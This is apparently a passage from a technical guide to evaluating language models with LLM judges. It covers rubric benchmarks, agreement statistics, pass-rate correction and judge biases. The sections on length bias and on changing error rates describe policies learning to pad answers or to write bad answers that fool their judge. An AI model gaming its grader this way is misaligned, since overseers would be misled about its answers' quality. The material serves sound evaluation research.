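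Neither formula corrects for badly chosen weights. The answer that recommends water, which makes burning oil erupt, scores 0.57, while an answer that says only "turn off the heat" scores 0.50. With a penalty of −10 instead of −4, the first answer scores 0.40 and the second 0.65.

### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?*. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections adds 7 points, and recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one subtracts 8. In the part of the benchmark they used, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

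Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. There is no separate axis for relevance. Accuracy covers whether the content is medically correct and hedged where the evidence is uncertain. Completeness covers whether the answer includes the steps, caveats and warning signs a physician would expect.

Agnoli and colleagues used these rubrics to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Most criteria reward including a correct statement, so an answer can lose accuracy points by leaving one out, and the accuracy score is not the share of statements that were correct. The negative criteria measure errors more directly. Where a rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of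 the overviews made one.

HealthBench's standard grader is GPT-4.1, which judges whether an answer meets each criterion. The same researchers compared its verdicts with physicians' on 3,000 examples. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another, similar to what OpenAI originally found.

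The grader thus agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but that is a modest standard, because 0.681 reflects frequent disagreement. The physicians' verdicts also cover only HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are general and shared by many conversations. Agreement on the criteria written for a single conversation, such as the one about warfarin, could be better or worse.

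### The whole rubric at once or one item at a time

A developer can give the judge the whole rubric in one call or make a separate call for each criterion. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared these and other methods with expert grades. The most relevant of their four tests has 48 long answers about biology, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. The figures below are average errors as a share of the scale, so 0.12 means that a typical grade was off by 12% of the full range:

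| Grader | Whole rubric in one call | One call per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

The larger models did slightly better when given the whole rubric in a single call, and the smaller ones did better with one item at a time. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's comes closest to clearly exceeding it. On a second biology test, in which the models graded AI agents' attempts to order DNA, all five did better with a single call. RAND recommends the single call as the default, partly because it is cheaper.

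That advice applies to total scores. If a judge wrongly passes one item and wrongly fails another, the total is still right, so a low error in the total doesn't show that the individual verdicts are correct. A developer who wants to know what answers leave out needs those verdicts and should check them separately. The models are also old now, and none was a reasoning model.

RAND also had three people without biology training grade the 48 answers. Their average error was 0.187, but they did not differ significantly from GPT-4.1 in the study's main test. On school essays, GPT-4.1 was significantly more accurate than three non-expert graders, and the researchers estimate it cost less than a thousandth as much. With so few graders, these results are weak evidence about non-experts in general.

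### Who writes the requirements

Experts write the most trustworthy rubrics, but few projects can pay physicians to write thousands of them, so a language model usually writes them from an expert's reference answers. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes Rubrics as Rewards, a project that used OpenAI models to turn reference answers into rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall, and each label has a fixed weight.

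This makes it practical to give every training question its own rubric. But if the reference answer omits a point, such as a drug interaction, the rubric will probably omit it too, and answers that mention it will get no credit for doing so. Models also judge importance differently from people. On the 20 questions in the 2024 TREC data for which assessors wrote their own lists, GPT-4o labelled 70% of its nuggets vital, while the assessors labelled 59% of theirs vital.

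Having a model rewrite a human rubric can make grading less accurate. When RAND asked models to rewrite grading instructions in more detail, accuracy on essays hardly changed, but on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.436.

Machine-written requirements are also easier to guess. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that a capable system can reproduce or approximate nuggets written by a language model. A system could draft its own list of likely nuggets and write a sentence for each. It would then score well partly because it resembles the model that wrote the test. For this reason, the paper's experiments use a collection whose nuggets people wrote without help from language models.

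### Why rubrics favour long answers

Most positive criteria have the form "mentions X". An extra sentence might meet one of them, and it loses points only if it contains a fault listed in the rubric. Suppose a sentence added to the oil-fire answer has a 30% chance of earning the 2 points for leaving the lid on and a 5% chance of incurring the 4-point penalty. On average it gains 0.6 points and loses 0.2, for a net gain of 0.4. An irrelevant sentence, such as one about the history of frying pans, loses no points. A policy trained on such a rubric can learn to pad its answers with extra sentences.

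The effect is visible in HealthBench scores. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on medical questions and answers, and all six improved on the benchmark. Completeness improved most, by 19 to 32 points for four of the models, compared with 4 to 7 points for accuracy. Communication quality fell for four of the six. The trained models also wrote longer answers, so the researchers applied a length adjustment from OpenAI's evaluation code, which subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below that.

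The largest model, Apertus-70B, had risen from 39.4% to 49.3%, a gain of 9.9 points. After the adjustment, its scores were 35.7% and 40.3%, a gain of 4.6 points. The size of the adjustment implies that its average answer grew from roughly 3,300 characters to 5,100. For two of the other models, the gain became a significant loss.

An evaluation can also set a hard length limit, such as TREC's 400 words, instead of penalizing length, so that every system has to choose what to include. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes another track's main score, which combines completeness with precision by taking the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and the share of sentences that their citations support. Padding lowers this score only when it lacks a supporting citation. Catching padding that has one takes a separate relevance grader or a criterion with a negative weight for unrequested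 material.

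## Measuring agreement with human graders and correcting the score

Any grader's scores mean little until someone compares them with human judgments of the same answers. A modest sample of human labels is enough for this comparison. Evaluators can also use those labels to correct the grader's overall score for its typical errors.

### From raw agreement to kappa

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested language models on questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety law. GPT-4o compared each answer with the agency's official reply and marked it as correct or incorrect. To check this judge, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's own answers by hand:

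| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge fails | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3% of answers. But some of that agreement would occur even if the judge never read the answers. A judge that passed 62.1% of them at random would agree with the humans on a pass 0.720 × 0.621 = 44.7% of the time and on a fail 0.280 × 0.379 = 10.6% of the time, or 55.3% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

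kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

Raw agreement can be high even when kappa is mediocre. In Wu and colleagues' data, the 85% agreement on completeness corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60 if both workers marked 75% of answers incomplete.

The judge makes twelve times as many false rejects as false accepts, which kappa doesn't show because it counts both types of error the same way. Many of the false rejects were answers with more detail than a short official reply, which the judge treated as the only standard. Two other numbers measure the types of error separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 61.2/72.0 = 0.85. *Specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 27.1/28.0 = 0.97.

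Kappa also depends on how common good answers are. Suppose the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded a stronger model whose answers were 95% correct. Raw agreement would be about 86%, but chance agreement would rise to 78% and kappa would fall to 0.35, even though the judge would be no worse at separating good answers from bad. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and conventional descriptions such as "substantial" for 0.61–0.80 can mislead. It's better to publish all four numbers in the table.

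### Choosing a statistic

Kappa suits two graders who sort answers into categories with no particular order. Other kinds of labels need other statistics:

| Labels | Statistic |
| --- | --- |
| Two graders, pass/fail or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two graders, a short ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Several graders, or some missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores whose exact values matter | Intraclass correlation (ICC) |
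| Scores used only to rank answers or models | Spearman's or Kendall's rank correlation |

Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 0 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that depends on its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Quadratic weights penalize each disagreement by the square of the difference, so on a 0–5 scale, confusing 0 with 5 is penalized 25 times as heavily as confusing 4 with 5. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used quadratic weights to evaluate a judge that scored, on a five-level scale, how much of a hidden equation a model had recovered. The judge's weighted kappa against the majority verdict of five experts was 0.84. Their judge of scientific validity had an unweighted kappa of 0.82,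 but the two values aren't directly comparable because weighting gives credit for near misses.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of graders, even if each labelled only some of the answers, and has versions for categories, ordered scales and numbers.

Unlike the ICC, rank correlation doesn't change if a judge scores every answer too high or too low by the same amount. This error is harmless if the scores are only used to compare models, but it matters if an answer needs a 4 to pass.

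### The human ceiling

Human graders disagree with each other, which limits how well any LLM judge can agree with them. In a 2024 study of German law exams, 23 graders marked the same 15 papers, and the gap between the highest and lowest mark for a paper averaged 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

A judge's kappa should be compared with the kappa between human raters. Chae and colleagues' two raters had a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so their judge, at 0.74, has clear room for improvement. Huang and colleagues' judges, each tested on a sample of 135 items, had kappas within the range found between pairs of experts.

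For numerical scores, it is possible to calculate a ceiling. Suppose several people score each answer and the researchers average their scores. The average still contains some noise. If R is the share of its variation that would recur with a new panel of similar people, then even a judge that knew the noise-free scores would have an expected correlation with the average of only √R. R rises with the number of people, k, according to the Spearman-Brown formula:

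R = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

R₁ is the reliability of one person's scores, which researchers can estimate from the correlation between two people's scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, did this for SummEval, 1,600 news summaries that three experts scored on four qualities. For relevance, R₁ was 0.453, so R for the three experts together was 1.359/1.906 = 0.713, and the ceiling was √0.713 = 0.845.

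The judge was Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model from 2024. These are its correlations with the experts' average scores:

| Quality | Judge with experts | One expert with the other two | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Consistency (faithfulness to the article) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The judge's correlation for consistency looks slightly better than for relevance. Compared with people, though, it did about as well as one expert on relevance and far worse on consistency. (The comparison slightly favours the judge, since an average of three experts is less noisy than an average of two.)

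A human ceiling can be too high if the graders have seen each other's scores. SummEval's experts scored the summaries twice, and their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 in the second round, when they could see each other's earlier scores. Some of that rise may reflect corrected mistakes, but some probably reflects experts moving their scores towards their colleagues'. Measuring agreement before graders see or discuss each other's scores gives a fairer ceiling.

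### Can a judge replace a reviewer?

The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks whether a judge could stand in for a randomly chosen member of a human panel. It works as follows:

1. Set aside one person's scores.
2. For each answer that this person scored, check whether the judge or the person comes closer to the rest of the panel.
3. Test whether the judge does at least as well as the person, after allowing it a small handicap, ε, because it is cheaper.
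4. Repeat this for everyone on the panel. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

With ε at 0.15, the judge can win even if it comes closest on fewer answers than the person does, by up to 15 percentage points. But the result has to be statistically significant, so the judge can also fail because there are too few answers.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to exam-style cases in German law. Five reviewers graded 45 solutions without knowing who had written them, with three reviewers per solution. On human-written solutions, the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, passed by winning against three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 did equally well, and four other judges failed. On model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini won against none of the reviewers, and the other judges' winning rates also fell.

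This result is worrying because most graders mainly score model-written answers, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 15 of the solutions were model-written, and each reviewer had graded about nine of them, whereas Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 answers per person. With nine, even a good judge would have difficulty winning. The 0.60 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.95. The judge's correlation with the reviewers was lower on model-written solutions too, at 0.64 compared with 0.76, but with only 15 solutions, that figure is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9.

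In the study, GPT-5.4-mini's mean score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' mean on a 100-point scale, but its scores for individual solutions differed from the reviewers' average by a mean of 10.8 points. The reviewers' own scores for the same solution typically spanned 24 points. A judge like this could be useful for comparing groups of solutions, but there is good reason to get a second opinion when a student's pass depends on its score.

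### Whose labels, and for which criterion

SummEval also has scores from five crowdworkers for the same 1,600 summaries. Narayanan compared the same judge's scores with both panels and found an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so a developer could truthfully report either number as "agreement with humans".

Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so random clicking doesn't explain why the judge's agreement with them was near zero. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did. Moving from a judge with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

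The expert and crowdworker panels seem to have measured different things. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on which article was being summarised, so they can't be used to decide which system writes better summaries. Standard reliability checks would not have revealed this, because both panels were internally consistent.

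Narayanan doesn't establish why the panels diverged, and SummEval is only one dataset. The experts differed from the crowdworkers in procedure as well as expertise, because only the experts had a second round. Still, an agreement figure should come with a description of who supplied the labels and how, since this is easy to include.

Agreement also varies between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) graded 64 chatbot replies to messages written from the perspective of people with psychosis. Clinicians helped develop seven yes/no criteria, and two people without clinical training labelled every reply. The majority vote of three LLM judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, a little below the 0.80 between the two people. For individual criteria, the judges' kappa with the consensus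 ranged from 0.97 for whether a reply failed to suggest professional help to 0.34 for whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion.

Each of these values is rough because it rests on only 64 replies, but the gap is large and easy to explain. Graders can readily check whether a reply suggests seeing a doctor, but they have to interpret whether it embellishes a delusion. The overall kappa hides the weak agreement on embellishment, which may be one of the most dangerous faults. Pooling the criteria can also inflate kappa, because a judge gets credit for marking common faults more often than rare ones. Developers who score relevance, factuality and completeness should therefore report agreement for each axis separately.

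### How well judges do in published studies

In healthcare, published agreement is fairly high. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026 and summarised three measures of agreement with experts:

| Measure | Studies | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.83 | 0.66–0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.78 | 0.59–0.88 |
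| Correlation | 13 | 0.69 | 0.40–0.94 |

These medians come from a small minority of the studies, and researchers whose judge agreed poorly with experts had less reason to publish. The rows also cover different sets of studies, so the small gap between median agreement and median kappa doesn't mean that chance accounts for little of the agreement. In one study that reported both, agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

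Measured agreement also depends on the choice of human standard. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard is very easy to meet because when experts split on a pass/fail question, either verdict matches at least one of them.

Agreement measured on ordinary inputs may not hold for unusual ones. In the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

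Results for long answers are less encouraging. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 7,323 comparisons between long answers in English and Chinese. Graders saw a reference answer and decided which of two answers was more accurate and complete, or declared a tie. Three people with doctorates agreed with the benchmark's labels 79.9% of the time on average. All the automatic methods scored much lower, including GPT-5 at 62.5%, o1-mini at 60.9% and ROUGE at 52.6%. Always choosing the longer answer matched the labels 47.7% of the time.

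The judges did especially badly on ties. Of the comparisons that people had labelled as ties, the best of seven models recognised only 9.2% in English and 14.6% in Chinese. On the Chinese questions, all the methods were also much less accurate when both answers came from models, which lends some support to the pattern in *BenGER*.

Fan and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so 62.5% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 would be right about ordinary pairs. The figure is also out of date as a measure of what judges can do, because several generations of models have appeared since GPT-5. The gap between GPT-5's accuracy and human accuracy is still informative for that period, since the people judged the same hard pairs. A team that plans to use a judge for close comparisons should test it on close comparisons, because good results on easy pairs are little guide to how it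 will do on hard ones.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a judge's typical errors are known, it is possible to correct its pass rate without finding the individual mistakes. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

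Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

For the fire-safety judge, the formula corrects the observed pass rate of 62.1% to (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 72%. This necessarily equals the human pass rate, because the error rates came from the same answers. The formula is useful when the judge later grades thousands of similar answers that nobody has labelled.

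The raw pass rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With this judge, a model that gets everything wrong passes 3% of the time, and a perfect model passes only 85% of the time. The errors cancel when the true pass rate is about 18%. The raw pass rate also understates differences between models, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as 8.2 points.

"True" here means what the human graders would have decided. If their labels are poor, the formula will faithfully reproduce their mistakes.

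### When the judge's errors change

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. Training can break this assumption. In the following constructed example, the "before" column uses the fire-safety judge's rounded error rates and the "after" column is invented. A policy trains against the judge and learns to write bad answers that look convincing to it:

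| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed pass rate | 62% | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| True pass rate | 72% | 71% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 72% | 88% |

The answers are no better, but the observed rate rises by 13 points because the judge now passes half of the bad answers instead of 3%. Correcting the score with the old error rates increases the false gain to 16 points. Only new human labels on answers from the trained policy would reveal the problem.

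Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. This helps when, for example, the labelled sample contains an unusually large number of bad answers, but not when the bad answers become harder to spot.

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, even when none of them was trained against it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, and measured each judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

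J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so a small J magnifies every error. When J is 0.09, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same error rates gave results further from the truth than the uncorrected scores.

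Raw scores also ranked the two models wrongly on maths questions. Their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the raw scores Mistral Large gave them differed by 4.6 points in the other direction. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison. This removes some of the savings from using a judge, since each new model needs its own human labels. In Chae and colleagues' study, for example, humans checked only GPT-4o's answers, so there is no sound way to correct the other four models' scores.

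### Confidence intervals and prediction-powered inference

A corrected rate is uncertain because both the test set and the labelled sample are limited. If t is the corrected rate, p the observed rate on n answers, and people have labelled G good and B bad answers, then approximately

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + t² × sens(1 − sens)/G + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/B ] / J²

The 95% confidence interval is t ± 1.96 × √variance. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable when there are few labels. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term of the variance, so beyond a certain point precision depends mainly on the number of human labels.

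Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines the two sources differently. It starts from the human pass rate on the labelled sample and uses the judge to adjust for luck in choosing that sample. A refined version called PPI++ uses the formula

estimate = human rate on sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on sample)

Suppose people pass 70% of 200 randomly chosen answers. The judge passes 60% of the same 200 and 62% of the full set of 5,000, which suggests the sample was slightly harder than average. If the weight λ is 0.7, the corrected estimate is 70% + 0.7 × 2% = 71.4%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

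PPI++ needs labelled answers from the model under evaluation, and these have to be representative of the full set, but it works much better with a poor judge. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found it more efficient than the sensitivity-and-specificity correction for pass/fail verdicts. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about 95% of the time, even when J differed widely between the models.

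### How many human labels to collect

The variance formulas give the number of randomly chosen answers people need to label for an interval of ±5 percentage points, assuming the judge has graded a very large number of answers. The weaker judge below has the error rates from Lee and colleagues' main example.

| Judge | Human labels alone | Sensitivity and specificity | PPI++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
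| Fire-safety judge (0.85 and 0.97, true rate 72%) | 310 | 230 | 130 |
| Weaker judge (0.90 and 0.70, true rate 33%) | 340 | 730 | 230 |

With the good judge, PPI++ cuts the number of human labels needed by more than half. With the weaker judge, the sensitivity-and-specificity correction needs over twice as many labels as using human labels alone, so a team would do better to report the human pass rate. Most projects that want a margin of ±5 points should therefore plan for 150 to 350 labels per model. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels.

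In an unusually favourable example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected pass rate is zero. Since a pass rate can't be negative, the interval is cut off at zero and loses its lower half.

Comparing two models takes more labels than scoring one, because both estimates are uncertain. With separate samples, each model needs twice as many labels to measure the difference as precisely as a single rate. Using the same questions for both models usually reduces the number needed, since a hard question tends to lower both scores.

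Estimating kappa takes a similar number of labelled answers. With 100, the fire-safety judge's kappa of 0.74 would have a margin of error of about ±0.14, and with 200, about ±0.10. A much smaller pilot is enough to show whether a judge is worth pursuing. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 good and 10 bad answers, then collecting more of whichever type contributes most to the uncertainty.

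The people who label the answers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which could influence their own. The final check should also include only answers that nobody used to improve the judge's prompt, or the agreement will look better than it is.

Specificity is the hardest measure to estimate precisely when most answers are good. In a random sample of 200 fire-safety answers, only about 56 would be bad. Even if the judge failed all 56, its true rate of false accepts could still be as high as 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 bad answers with no false accepts, which means drawing more than 1,000 answers at random. A team that plans to train a policy against the judge should deliberately look for bad answers, since false accepts are the errors that training can exploit.

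## Testing a grader for instability and bias

A grader's errors can be random or systematic. Random error gives the same answer a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. Systematic error makes the score follow something other than quality, such as length, and it recurs on every run:

score = quality + bias + noise

Averaging a judge's scores over repeated runs reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a long answer deserves a 3, but the judge gives long answers an extra half-point, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8. A single run will typically land within 0.8 of 3.5. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the average of 16 runs will typically land within 0.2 of 3.5, which is still half a point too high.

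Checks of reliability and of agreement with people can miss this kind of error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated ratings of language learners' requests, with a length bias built into the LLM judge. Neither check revealed the bias. It appeared only when the gap between judge and human scores was regressed on length, which showed that the gap grew by 0.23 points for every 9.5 extra words. Human scores also rose with length, because polite phrases add words, so the judge's correlation with length (0.56, against 0.38 for people) is not enough on its own to show bias.

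### Repeating the same judgment

Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured random error by running three open-weight judges three times each on identical inputs. The tasks included deciding whether news summaries were faithful to their articles and comparing chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. Consistency here is Krippendorff's alpha between runs, where 1 means identical verdicts. Accuracy on the summaries is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%.

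| Judge | Consistency, summaries | Consistency, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

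Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off random sampling hurts accuracy, but accuracy was at most 0.7 points lower than in an average single run, no more than the normal variation between runs. The main drawback is losing the gain from a majority vote.

Instability matters most when the models being compared have similar scores. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score ten models at several settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. On ASQA, where average scores ranged from 3.03 to 8.66, no model changed rank. On WikiEval, a set of 50 questions where the averages ranged only from 6.60 to 8.62, a small rise in temperature moved one model from fourth place to sixth.

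### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest study of these problems, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covers both random and systematic error. The researchers collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers, using three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons labelled by human preference), JudgeBench (350 comparisons labelled by objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). They turned off sampling, as well as built-in reasoning where the model allowed it.

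On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance alone can't explain the gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), guessing would be right a third of the time, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Norman and colleagues report about 0.48, probably because their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa includes them. That kappa implies about 65% agreement over all comparisons. If a third of those were ties, the judges matched people on only about a quarter of the ties. Anyone reporting both statistics should calculate them on the same items.

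Judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, a shift of 15 places, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. Much of this movement occurs because MT-Bench can't separate good judges, with a kappa difference of only 0.03 between 5th and 15th place. On JudgeBench, the same judges' kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88, so it is more useful than MT-Bench for choosing a judge of correctness.

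To measure position bias, the researchers showed each pair in both orders. These are five of the judges:

| Judge | Consistency on reruns | Position bias | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
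| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on reruns but also had the strongest position bias. It would look almost perfectly reliable if rerun with the answers in one order, but swapping them changed more than a third of its JudgeBench verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

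MiniMax M2.7 changed almost as many MT-Bench verdicts as Qwen 3 8B did when the answer order was swapped, but its position bias was small because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Its lower consistency on reruns suggests that many of the changes were random. Distinguishing position bias from random instability requires both swapping the answers and rerunning the judge with the order unchanged.

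Norman and colleagues recommend running each judgment at least three times, swapping the answers' positions, using at least two benchmarks, and not calling a judge reliable if its position bias exceeds 0.10. That threshold needs care because the published bias values may be on a scale twice as large as the paper's definition implies. The paper defines position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%, so a judge that changes 19% of its verdicts when the answers are swapped would normally score at most about 0.095. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret.

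### Whether longer answers still score higher

The same study found almost no length bias. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The researchers suggest that newer models are less sensitive to length, but they warn against generalising from one prompt and one way of measuring the effect.

Xian and colleagues did find an effect when GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 scored long answers one at a time. On two factual datasets, Claude's scores rose with length, while GPT-4o and Gemini gave fewer very low scores to long answers. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the judges' scores rose more steeply with length than human scores did. (The paper's introduction denies any significant length bias in LLM judges, but its results and conclusion describe one.)

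The studies may conflict because Xian and colleagues used older judges, longer answers and individual scores instead of comparisons. Both studies also relied on naturally occurring answers, in which length and quality are confounded. If longer answers are usually more complete, a fair judge will favour them. If they are usually worse, a judge's bias towards length can offset its preference for quality, leaving a correlation near zero between length and the judge's verdicts. An analyst who pools both orders of each pair but forgets to reverse the sign of the length difference will also find a correlation near zero for any judge that ignores position.

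A controlled test can isolate the effect of length by changing only the length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares answers with versions that contain added filler. Three judges preferred the versions with filler, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 where 0 means no preference, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals (−0.12). All four usually recognised that a shortened answer was worse, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, so a judge that can detect missing content may still favour padding.

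Length also predicts the verdicts of newer judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from physicians, and each model ranked all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since completeness was one of the criteria.

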